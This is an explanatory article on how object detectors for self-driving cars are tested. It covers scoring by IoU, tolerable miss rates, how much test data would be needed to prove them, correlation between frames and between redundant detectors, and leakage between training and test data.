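# Testing object detectors for self-driving cars, and why large training sets make it harder

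## What an object detector does and how it is usually tested

An object detector is a program that marks the objects in sensor data and gives each one a position, a class (such as pedestrian, car or bicycle) and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find other road users. Their sensors include cameras and usually also radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Another part of the software, the planner, uses the detector's list of objects to decide how to steer and brake. If the detector leaves a person off the list, the planner cannot brake for them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes this error from two that sound milder: misjudging a road user's speed and assigning the wrong class, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist.

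An object detector learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples, not from a description written by engineers. The engineers collect recordings and have people or other programs add labels, each giving one object's location and class. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the detector's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is close to the labels. A detector usually has millions of weights, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about which objects it will find by reading them.

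### From a camera frame to a list of objects

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public driving dataset from cars with six cameras, each recording twelve frames a second at 1,600 by 900 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, one frame is an array of about 4.3 million numbers.

In a typical detector, these numbers pass through a stack of layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger patterns that combine them. The result is a coarse grid in which each cell summarises one region of the image. For every cell, the final layers predict one or more boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size and a score for each class. This produces thousands of boxes per frame, nearly all with scores close to zero, and often several for the same object. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box in each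 group of overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. Some newer designs are trained to predict each object only once and skip this step. Finally, the program drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold chosen by the developers.

A detector can miss a pedestrian at several stages. The network may never propose a box for her. If she walks close beside someone else, non-maximum suppression may treat their two boxes as duplicates and remove hers. The confidence threshold may also remove her box if its score is low, say 0.2. The confidence score is not necessarily a probability, so we can't assume that nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 are correct without checking the scores against labels.

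A planner needs positions in metres, so many driving detectors output three-dimensional boxes on the road, each with a length, width, height and heading. Two- and three-dimensional boxes are scored in much the same way, but the scoring is easier to follow in two dimensions.

### Scoring one frame

To score a frame, a tester compares the reported boxes with the labelled ones and decides which ones match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the reported box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area falls to 2,000, the total rises to 6,000, and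 the IoU is 0.33. Testers commonly accept a match when the IoU is at least 0.5.

Suppose a frame has four labelled pedestrians, A to D, and the detector reports five pedestrian boxes above a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Reported box | Confidence | Nearest label | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | 0.82 | true positive |
| 2 | 0.90 | B | 0.60 | true positive |
| 3 | 0.70 | C | 0.33 | false positive |
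| 4 | 0.55 | none (a litter bin) | 0 | false positive |
| 5 | 0.30 | D | 0.71 | true positive |

A true positive is a reported box that matches a labelled object of the same class, and a false positive is a reported box that matches none. A labelled object without a matching box is a miss, or false negative. Pedestrian C is a miss here, although the detector drew a box that covers half of her. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, which in this frame is 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, which is 3 of 4, or 75%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 25%.

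These figures can change a lot without any change to the network. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.5 removes box 5, so D becomes a miss and the miss rate doubles to 50%. Raising it to 0.8 also removes both false positives, which brings precision to 100%, but the detector still misses half the pedestrians. Returning the threshold to 0.25 and accepting matches from an IoU of 0.3 makes box 3 count for C, and the miss rate falls to zero. A miss rate therefore means little without the threshold and matching rule used to calculate it. Researchers often report average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a detector running in a car on the road needs one.

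Overlap can be too strict a test when boxes are compared from above. A pedestrian seen from above is perhaps half a metre across, so a detector that places him 60 centimetres too far away gets an IoU of zero, the same as if it had reported nothing. Caesar and colleagues therefore match objects in nuScenes by the distance between their centres on the ground, and average the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The misplaced pedestrian counts as missed at the 0.5-metre limit and as detected at the other three.

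The tester also has to check which objects are counted. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the nuScenes rules exclude labelled objects from which neither lidar nor radar received a return. A detector can therefore miss a person who is visible to the camera, with no effect on its score, if neither sensor received a return from her. Annotators also labelled 23 classes, but the detection benchmark uses only ten.

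The per-frame miss rate also doesn't show how misses are spread over time. Annotators labelled nuScenes at two frames per second in scenes of 20 seconds, so a pedestrian who stays in view can supply 40 labels from a single encounter with the car. Suppose there are ten such pedestrians. A detector that misses each of them in 4 of the 40 frames has a miss rate of 10% per frame, and so does a detector that finds nine of them in every frame and never reports the tenth. The first is probably adequate for the planner, since the gaps are short, but the second gives the planner no warning of the tenth person.

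### Training, validation and test data

A detector with millions of weights can come close to memorising the recordings it was trained on, so its score on those recordings is a poor guide to its performance on new streets. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings such as the confidence threshold. They keep the test set aside for the final score, because picking the best of twenty versions on a set of recordings fits the choice to those recordings. According to *SimPB++* (2026), nuScenes and Argoverse 2, a similar collection from American cities, each contain 1,000 scenes, split into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing.

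In practice, researchers are less strict than this. The open-vocabulary paper just mentioned, for instance, reports all its results on the nuScenes validation scenes, which hold 6,019 labelled frames and roughly 122,000 objects. How developers divide the data also matters, because two frames half a second apart are nearly the same picture. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of models that generate driving video, keeps each trip within a single set and assigns 85% of its data to training, 5% to validation and 10% to testing.

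Hoss and colleagues divide any such test into four parts: a statement about the system, a measure for it, the conditions of the test, and a reference that supplies the right answers. For a detector, the statement might be that it misses fewer than one in a hundred pedestrians within 50 metres. The measure is the miss rate, the test recordings supply the conditions, and the labels are the reference. In most of this work, a tester replays stored sensor data to the detector and scores the output, and can test the next version on the same recordings. During a replay the car does not react to what the detector outputs, so an early mistake cannot lead it into a situation that the recording does not contain.

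Test data must match the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the driving system is meant to work. The scenes in nuScenes come from Boston and Singapore, with rain in 19.4% of the labelled frames and darkness in 11.6%. A good score on nuScenes is evidence that a detector works in dense traffic in those two cities, but hardly any evidence that it works on a snowy country road. *TruckDrive* (2026) offers 3,828 sequences for heavy trucks, mostly on highways. These would be a poor test for a city taxi, and adding more of the same kind would not change that. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from the standards body ASAM, asks that data represent the operational design domain, but concedes that the industry lacks a credible method for measuring whether the data are diverse enough.

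### The training set as the requirements

Car makers have an established way to test software. Engineers write down what the software must do, turn those requirements into a design and then into code, and testers check the result against the requirements. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) examined what happens to this procedure when a system learns from data. In the slides to their paper, they write that the requirements and the high-level design "are implicit in training data". The labelled examples serve as the specification, so testers have several million labelled boxes instead of written requirements.

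If nearly everyone labeled "pedestrian" in the training set is walking on two legs, a detector can learn that a pedestrian is something that walks on two legs, and it will then miss people in wheelchairs. Nobody decided this and the code has no bug, and the detector may agree almost perfectly with its training examples. If testers had a requirement such as "detect every person on or near the road", they could think of wheelchair users and check whether the detector finds them. With only the examples to work from, they have to notice that wheelchair users are missing.

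A test set from the same recordings does not help much, because it has the same gap. If 10,000 labelled test pedestrians include five wheelchair users and the detector misses all five, those misses add 0.05 percentage points to the miss rate. If the test set includes no wheelchair users, the detector's failure to detect them does not affect the miss rate at all.

Hoss and colleagues found the same difficulty in the literature on ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in cars. The standard is based on the assumption that engineers can fully specify every function. For perception, the only full specification available seems to be the training set itself, so testing against the standard remains incomplete in principle.

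Some written requirements do exist. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which Hoss and colleagues also review, demands a minimum field of view and calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near its edges. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for manufacturers to provide at least the rates of false negatives and false positives. The instructions that dataset makers give their annotators come closest to a written definition of a pedestrian, and the nuScenes instructions are public. Their 23 classes include several types of pedestrian as well as mobility devices, which gives a tester who reads the list a reason to think of wheelchair users. But labelling instructions don't specify how often a detector may miss each kind of object, so somebody else has to write that requirement.

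Koopman and Wagner proposed separating the learned part from simpler safety functions that engineers can verify with existing methods, and relying on those functions to keep the car safe. Engineers would then not have to certify the learned part by itself, and safety would depend less on the detector. The benefit is smaller where the simpler function also needs to know that somebody is in the road, because engineers must then establish what that function can detect.

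### How large the datasets have become

When the specification consists of examples, a tester can at least look through them all if there are few enough. KITTI, a 2012 dataset from Karlsruhe that much early work relied on, has about 15,000 labelled frames. A tester who spent ten seconds on each frame would finish in about one working week.

*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) cites a survey that had counted 265 driving datasets by 2024. The table below shows a few of the best known and two of the largest public ones from 2025 and 2026. Most of the hour counts come from *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026), and the box counts for the three oldest sets come from Caesar and colleagues.

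| Dataset | Year | Hours of driving | Object labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | 1.5 (6 with all raw recordings) | 200,000 3D boxes |
| nuScenes | 2019 | 5.5 | 1.4 million 3D boxes |
| Waymo Open | 2019 | 5.5 at first, later 11.3 | 12 million 3D boxes in the first release |
| Argoverse 2 | 2021 | 4.2 to 5.6 | 3D boxes in 26 categories |
| Zenseact Open | 2023 | 9.7 | one labelled frame per recording |
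| NVIDIA Physical AI | 2025 | 1,727 | public for a small part at most |
| CROWD | 2026 | 36,204 | machine-made boxes, unchecked |

These counts depend on what each source includes. *TaCarla* (2026) gives 80,256 labelled objects for KITTI's detection benchmark, well under half the figure in the table. The recordings also differ. CROWD uses dashcam videos from YouTube, which have one forward view and no lidar. NVIDIA's 310,895 clips come from more than 2,500 cities, and each has lidar and several camera views.

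As datasets grew from about ten hours to more than a thousand, labelling shifted from people to software. At the nuScenes rate of two labelled frames per second, NVIDIA's public set would need 12.4 million labelled frames, about 310 times as many as nuScenes has. Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, judge human labelling prohibitive at the scale of a vehicle fleet and automatic labelling the only viable option. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes the carmaker's cloud system, which automatically labels objects, lane boundaries, signs and traffic lights in clips of about 30 seconds. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, found no public labels for NVIDIA's set. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a driving competition, used a labelled subset of about 10,000 clips, roughly 3%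 of the set.

Datasets for evaluation have stayed small. Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues observe that the field has split between huge machine-labelled datasets for training and small, carefully checked ones for evaluation. Their group's KITScenes Multimodal, which appeared in 2026, has 11.8 hours of data from three German cities. Companies hold far more data than they publish. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a private NVIDIA collection of about 3.1 million 20-second clips, or roughly 17,000 hours of driving, filmed by seven cameras at once.

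Developers gather this much data because detectors tend to improve with more examples and more varied ones, but the volume makes almost every part of testing harder. Nobody can inspect all of it, since one person watching every camera view in that private collection for 40 hours a week would need about 58 years. Independent test data are harder to guarantee because a new test drive may follow a street that is already in the training set. Programs produce some of the labels, and their mistakes can end up in both the detector and the answers used to score it. Common errors mostly disappear with more training, and the rare ones that remain may never appear in a test of ordinary size. Each time developers add recordings and retrain, the detector's weights change, so somebody has to show that the old test results still hold.

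## Setting a tolerable miss rate and working out how much test data would prove it

Before testers can pass or fail a detector, somebody has to decide how many objects it may miss. Engineers usually start from the number of failures they would accept in the whole vehicle and work down to the detector. In a 2016 paper, Koopman and Wagner imagine a fleet of one million cars, each driven one hour a day, with a target of one catastrophic computer failure in the fleet every 1,000 days. The fleet drives a billion hours in that time, so the target is one such failure per billion hours, comparable to what aviation permits. Confirming that rate by driving would take at least a billion hours, and several times as many for statistical confidence.

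### From failures per hour to misses per encounter

Hoss and colleagues report similar targets from research on automated driving. The paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, sets a limit of about one safety-critical failure per billion hours. A related paper requires ten million hours between failures of the perception subsystem (the sensors and the software that interprets them), counting only failures that could make the car drive unsafely. Berk, whom they also review, requires the failure rates of perception, planning and actuation to add up to less than a single target, so perception can account for only part of the allowed rate. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, suggest a share between a tenth and a half for perception,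 and add that the choice needs more research and public debate.

A tester converts an hourly limit into a limit per encounter by dividing it by the number of encounters per hour in which a miss would be dangerous. Suppose a car comes across an object lying in its lane once in 5,000 km (a hypothetical rate). At an average of 50 km/h, that is once in 100 hours, or 0.01 encounters per hour. If the car is allowed one dangerous miss in ten million hours, the detector can miss at most one such object in 100,000. With the billion-hour target, it can miss at most one in ten million. For pedestrians who step in front of the car once an hour, both limits would be a hundred times stricter.

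Some misses do no harm, because the pedestrian steps back or a separate emergency brake stops the car. Berk and his co-authors therefore weight each failure by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the object's position, since an object missed straight ahead is more likely to matter than one far to the side. If only one miss in ten were dangerous, the limits could be ten times looser, but the tester would need evidence that the fraction is that low. The examples below use a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, which is looser than both limits for the object in the lane. In Koopman and Wagner's fleet, this limit would still allow one missed object every day.

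None of the standards and rules that Hoss and colleagues reviewed sets a numeric limit on a detector's miss rate. UL 4600 calls for manufacturers to report the rate but gives no maximum, and the American road safety agency NHTSA leaves them to follow and document their own safety process. The review covers documents only up to early 2021, so some rules in force in 2026 may set a limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) represents the acceptable share of hazards with a symbol and gives no value for it. A tester will probably have to derive and defend a limit, but should first check whether the current rules for the vehicle contain one.

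### From frames to encounters

A limit per encounter is awkward to check, because most detector results are per frame. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found the same gap in published safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. One template it reviewed doesn't connect its sample claim that the vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles to its sample claim that the detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

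Multiplying per-frame miss rates gives the chance of a run of misses only if a miss in one frame doesn't affect the chance of a miss in the next. Many driving systems include a tracker, a program that follows each object from frame to frame and keeps it on the list through short gaps. Suppose the tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row and the detector misses 5% of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing nine particular frames would be 0.05⁹, or about 2 in a trillion. A run of nine could begin at 47 different points in an approach of 55 frames, but the chance of one would still be below one in ten billion, which would satisfy every target mentioned so far.

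This multiplication is valid only if the frames are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent. A detector with the same 5% miss rate may find 95% of cars in every frame and never find the rest, like the tenth pedestrian in the earlier example. It would then fail in one encounter out of 20. The same per-frame miss rate is therefore compatible with encounter miss rates that differ by a factor of several hundred million.

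The cause of the misses affects how strongly they cluster. Salay and colleagues consider errors in locating an oncoming car. If falling rain disturbs the measurements, they treat the error in each frame as independent of the others. If the car's surface reflects poorly, the error will recur in every frame.

### The stopped-car safety case

Salay and colleagues worked through the whole calculation for one hazard, a stationary car in the lane ahead. They tested PointPillars, a detector for lidar data, on KITTI recordings, assuming ten frames a second and a top speed of 40 km/h. They used braking physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption of braking that would cause a crash. In the worst case, the interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and the automated car accelerates as hard as it can, so 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough. Their tracker drops an object only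 after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash.

They then counted only how often the detector missed the car directly ahead. They did this separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones, which had more than ten objects within 40 metres. For each group, they calculated an upper limit on the true miss rate at 99% confidence, then used that limit to calculate the chance of 14 or more misses in the longest possible approach, which lasts 55 frames.

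| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on approaches with 14 or more misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

The detector did slightly better in the crowded frames, where it missed the car three times. The upper limit is still much higher, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a considerably worse detector. Converting from frames to approaches then widens the gap between the limits for crowded and ordinary frames from a factor of 1.6 to about 180. The combined limit is about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues estimate that 3.5% of scenes are crowded, but these contribute 89% of the combined limit, so even a million more ordinary frames could lower it by 11% at most.

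For stopped cars, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate is far too high. Salay and colleagues assume that the self-driving car meets a stopped car at every intersection, and that intersections are 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h, that is 80 approaches an hour, so the limit allows a crash every 125 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test data cannot rule out crashes that frequent.

The limit also depends on two favourable choices. Salay and colleagues used the normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation raises the crowded miss rate limit from 11% to about 15%, and the chance of 14 misses from 0.2% to more than 3%. They also treated the frames as independent, but acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame. Without an assumption about how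 misses cluster, the evidence is very weak. A miss rate of 5.2% means an average of 2.9 misses in 55 frames. If the misses were concentrated in a few approaches, with 14 in each, one approach in five could end in a crash.

### How many encounters without a miss

Scoring each encounter as a single pass or fail avoids having to convert per-frame results into per-encounter results. A tester first defines a miss, for example as the detector failing to report an object early enough for the car to brake, and then scores independent encounters with different objects.

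If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding one object is 1 − p, and the chance of finding n objects in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be small for a detector that is only just bad enough to fail. Call the acceptable chance α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = α and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000 and α = 0.05, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.000100005, or about 29,960 encounters without a miss. For small p, 3 ÷ p is a good approximation at 95% confidence. The table also shows the driving distance required if the object appears once in 5,000 km.

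| Limit on the miss rate | Encounters without a miss | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 million km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,960 | 150 million km |
| 1 in 100,000 (ten-million-hour target) | 299,600 | 1.5 billion km |
| 1 in 10 million (billion-hour target) | 30 million | 150 billion km |

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need almost three and a half years to cover 150 million km. Existing collections are far too small. NVIDIA's private collection of 17,000 hours would contain about 170 such encounters if the cars averaged 50 km/h. Even if the developers kept all of it out of training and the detector found every object, the result would show only that the miss rate is below about 1.7%. Developers also want rare encounters for training, which leaves fewer for the test.

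The amount of ordinary driving needed for a test doesn't depend on how common the object is. If a car meets one object ten times as often as another, it collects encounters ten times as fast, but the tolerable miss rate per encounter is ten times lower, so the test needs ten times as many encounters. For a target of one dangerous miss in ten million hours, the test takes about 30 million hours of ordinary driving without a miss, whatever the object. Testers can shorten this only by obtaining encounters faster than ordinary driving supplies them, by searching recordings or collecting rare objects on purpose.

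Even a good detector can fail this test. One whose true miss rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of finishing without a miss. Testers can allow some misses if they fix the number in advance and collect more encounters. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, they need about 47,400 encounters if they allow one miss and 63,000 if they allow two. They cannot keep adding encounters after each miss until the detector passes, because that would give a bad detector repeated chances to pass by luck.

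In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) calculated that a test for a limit of 1 miss in 1,000, at 95% confidence, needs 19,439 independent samples to give a detector twice as good as required an 80% chance of passing. A test that allows no misses needs only about 3,000 samples, but a detector that good will probably fail it.

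### How much correlated frames are worth

Testers who have frame results can correct them for correlation with the design effect, a quantity from survey statistics. Surveyors face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, whose answers tend to agree. If each encounter supplies m frames and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter, the design effect is

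1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would estimate the miss rate equally well. Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, from 250 encounters of 40 frames each, and ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 490 independent ones. If the detector misses nothing, a tester who treats all 10,000 as independent would claim a miss rate below 0.03%, but the corrected limit is about 0.6%.

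Labelling more frames of the same encounters adds almost nothing. With 400 frames from each encounter, the test set would grow to 100,000 frames, but at the same correlation they would be worth only 499 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 250 encounters can never be worth more than 500 independent frames, however many frames the testers label. Recording another 250 encounters would double the number of independent frames the set is worth.

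The tester has to estimate the correlation from data, and it may differ between objects. A single average could hide the most important case, in which the detector misses a few unusual objects in every frame. The correction also adjusts only the estimated precision of the miss rate per frame. To find the miss rate per encounter, the tester still has to examine complete encounters.

### Testing by driving the whole car

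Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure calculation to complete cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

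If deaths do occur, the required test distance grows. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that RAND's method requires almost 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers.

RAND's 440 million km without a death is of the same order as the 150 million km for the rare object in the lane, and both come from the zero-failure formula. RAND's benchmark, the human death rate, is more lenient than the targets above. At 50 km/h, it amounts to one death in about 3 million hours, while the targets call for ten million or one billion hours between failures. A road test covers planning, braking and everything else that a detector test leaves out, but testers cannot repeat it on stored data. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that a change to most parts of the system would in principle require the whole drive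 again.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of producing this evidence with labelled images. They started from German traffic in 2019, with about one death per 250 million km, and assumed that the public would expect automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer. Because consecutive frames are so similar, they counted only one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven. After adding the statistical factor and allotting perception a share of the risk, they estimated that the test would need 1.5 trillion frames in the most favourable case. Labelling these would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual output, not including the cost of correcting label errors. They acknowledge that several inputs are rough assumptions, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for such a test to be practical.

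### Splitting the claim into parts

Testers can reduce the data they need by proving several modest claims and multiplying the rates. Vaicenavicius and colleagues illustrate this with a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and brakes for stationary obstacles. If obstacles appear less than once in 100 km, and the car fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, it collides less than once in 100,000 km. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. A tester who wants 90% confidence overall can therefore allow, say, an 8% chance of error for one claim and 2% for the other.

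A stricter target of one collision per million km can be split into two limits, one obstacle per 1,000 km and one failure per 1,000 encounters. If the true rates are half these limits, 15,922 detector samples and 26,498 km of road observations give each test an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below the limit. Proving the target directly at the same confidence would take 2.3 million km without a collision, so testing the two limits separately appears to require much less driving.

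Most of that advantage disappears if the detector samples have to come from ordinary driving. With one obstacle every 2,000 km, 15,922 independent encounters would take almost 32 million km. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest collecting the detector samples in designed experiments and estimating the frequency of obstacles from existing road data. The experiments are useful only if the detector responds to their obstacles as it would to real ones, which the statistics cannot establish. A claim about how often obstacles occur is easier to prove, since counting them does not involve the detector.

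Vaicenavicius and colleagues also avoid assuming that frames are independent. To miss an obstacle throughout the approach, the detector must miss it in every frame, including the one taken at the distance where it is usually most reliable. The miss rate at that distance is therefore an upper limit on the miss rate for the whole encounter, however the misses cluster. If a detector misses 5% of objects at its best distance, this conservative limit is 5% per encounter, with no reduction for the detector's other chances to see the object.

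Salay and colleagues split the claim further, by hazard and by conditions such as crowding. Each part then needs enough data of its own, and one poorly tested part can dominate the result, as their stopped-car case shows. Salvi and colleagues restrict the claim instead. Their program groups driving conditions, such as clear weather on a city street in daytime, and calculates each group's error rate with an allowance for sampling error. Developers can then rely on the detector only in groups with good evidence, while a monitor checks for other conditions during the drive.

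That is sensible if the car can stop or hand over control safely when conditions change. But if a tester chooses groups because they had few errors, the same recordings will understate those groups' error rate, because some will have had few errors by luck. The tester would need fresh recordings from the chosen groups to confirm the rate.

### Starting from prior confidence

In the zero-failure test, 95% confidence means that a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the tolerable limit would fail the test 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that the detector is good enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which uses the test results to update a degree of belief held before the test.

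A standard Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that assessors rarely know that much, and that adding details for convenience can make a system look safer than the evidence warrants. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the system meets its design goal". It then finds the least favourable result that any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

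They applied it to RAND's problem, with a design goal of cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to become 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

The same calculation works for a detector. Suppose the limit is 1 miss in 10,000 and the design goal is 1 in a million. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs about 7,500 encounters without a miss, while one with 10% needs about 52,000. An assessor with 95% prior confidence needs none, because they already believe what the test was supposed to show. The method is logically sound, but assessors who rely on prior confidence to reduce testing need good reasons for that confidence.

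Zhao and colleagues would take those reasons from simulations, from the record of similar systems, and above all from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and whose correctness engineers can verify in the usual way. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of a learned component correct. The argument is therefore stronger for a car with an independent emergency brake than for the detector alone. A high average score alone gives an assessor little basis for being 90% sure about a new detector, especially for rare objects.

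The method also requires much more driving after a failure. In one example, a single death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Moving to a new city can also require a lot of driving. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, another 19 million miles there are enough. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong grounds for expecting the car to meet its goal in the first city, but has only a weaker belief about how the two cities compare.

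### Two detectors instead of one

Engineers often use redundancy to make a reliable system from less reliable parts. A car could run two detectors and brake if either one reports a person. If each misses 1 person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Showing that each detector meets the 1 in 1,000 rate would take about 3,700 encounters without a miss, after correcting for running two tests. Showing a joint miss rate of one in a million directly would take about 3 million.

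This saving depends almost entirely on independence. Gottschalk and colleagues give the calculation for detectors whose errors are correlated. If each has the miss rate p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation is zero if the misses are unrelated and one if the detectors always miss the same objects. With p = 1 in 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the first term is one in a million and the second is about 100 in a million. The pair therefore misses about 1 person in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the rate for independent detectors. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the joint miss rate is about eleven times the rate for independent detectors.

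The correlations they measured were much higher. They trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise either handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. Networks trained on the same images had error correlations of about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Changing a network's design or starting weights made almost no difference. Training each network on separate images helped more, but the correlations were still about 0.58 and 0.65, and average accuracy fell (from 72% to 66% on the photographs). At a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would both miss about 1 in 1,700, so the second would catch only 40% of the people the first misses.

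These are toy tasks with error rates far above those of a usable driving detector, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But a plausible cause of the correlations is that some inputs are hard for both networks, such as a badly written letter, just as a person half hidden behind a van is hard for two camera detectors. Shared training data can add to the correlation. If a company trains both detectors on one large archive with hardly any wheelchair users, both may miss them.

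Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different mistakes. They reduced the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to get the full saving in test data. Camera, lidar and radar differ more than two views of a digit, since a camera can fail in darkness that doesn't affect lidar. They may do better, but a tester has to measure how often they miss the same object. Braking whenever any detector reports something also causes more false alarms, and requiring two detectors to agree brings back some misses.

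Proving that the correlation between the two detectors' errors is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, so redundancy saves little test data. For a joint miss rate near one in a million, the correlation has to be around 0.001 or less. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing this would take at least 2.7 million encounters scored with both detectors, even if their errors were completely unrelated. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million.

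## Choosing test recordings that the training data do not already contain

Thirty thousand encounters without a miss are good evidence only if the training data did not contain the objects encountered. Even when the training and test sets have no frames in common, both may show the same pedestrians or streets. Engineers use the term leakage for shared information that makes the test score too high. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes two forms. Nearly identical images from one recording can end up in both sets, or separate recordings can show the same part of a city.

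### Splitting by frame, drive, date, place or city

| Split by | What it keeps apart | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Individual images | The same objects, a fraction of a second apart |
| Drive | Whole encounters | Streets, parked cars and weather from other drives |
| Date | Traffic, weather and roadworks of particular days | Streets, buildings and cars that always park in the same spot |
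| Place | Streets and everything fixed beside them | The city's style of road and building |
| City | Whole cities | The sensors, and often the country's signs and vehicles |

The easiest method, drawing the test set at random from all the frames, puts frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. With 30% of a video's frames in the test set, both neighbours of a test frame are also test frames only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The other 91% of test frames have at least one direct neighbour in the training set, showing the same pedestrian a moment earlier or later. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes this problem in VisDrone, a collection of drone videos for testing detectors, where a model can score well by memorising the background.

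The mistake is common. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at one car maker. All six who prepared data or trained models had come across leakage, at work or in earlier projects, and most of them attributed it to how the data had been split. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and divided them at random. The designers and verification engineers could not recall a case of their own. A tester who works apart from the developers should therefore ask for the list of recordings in each set.

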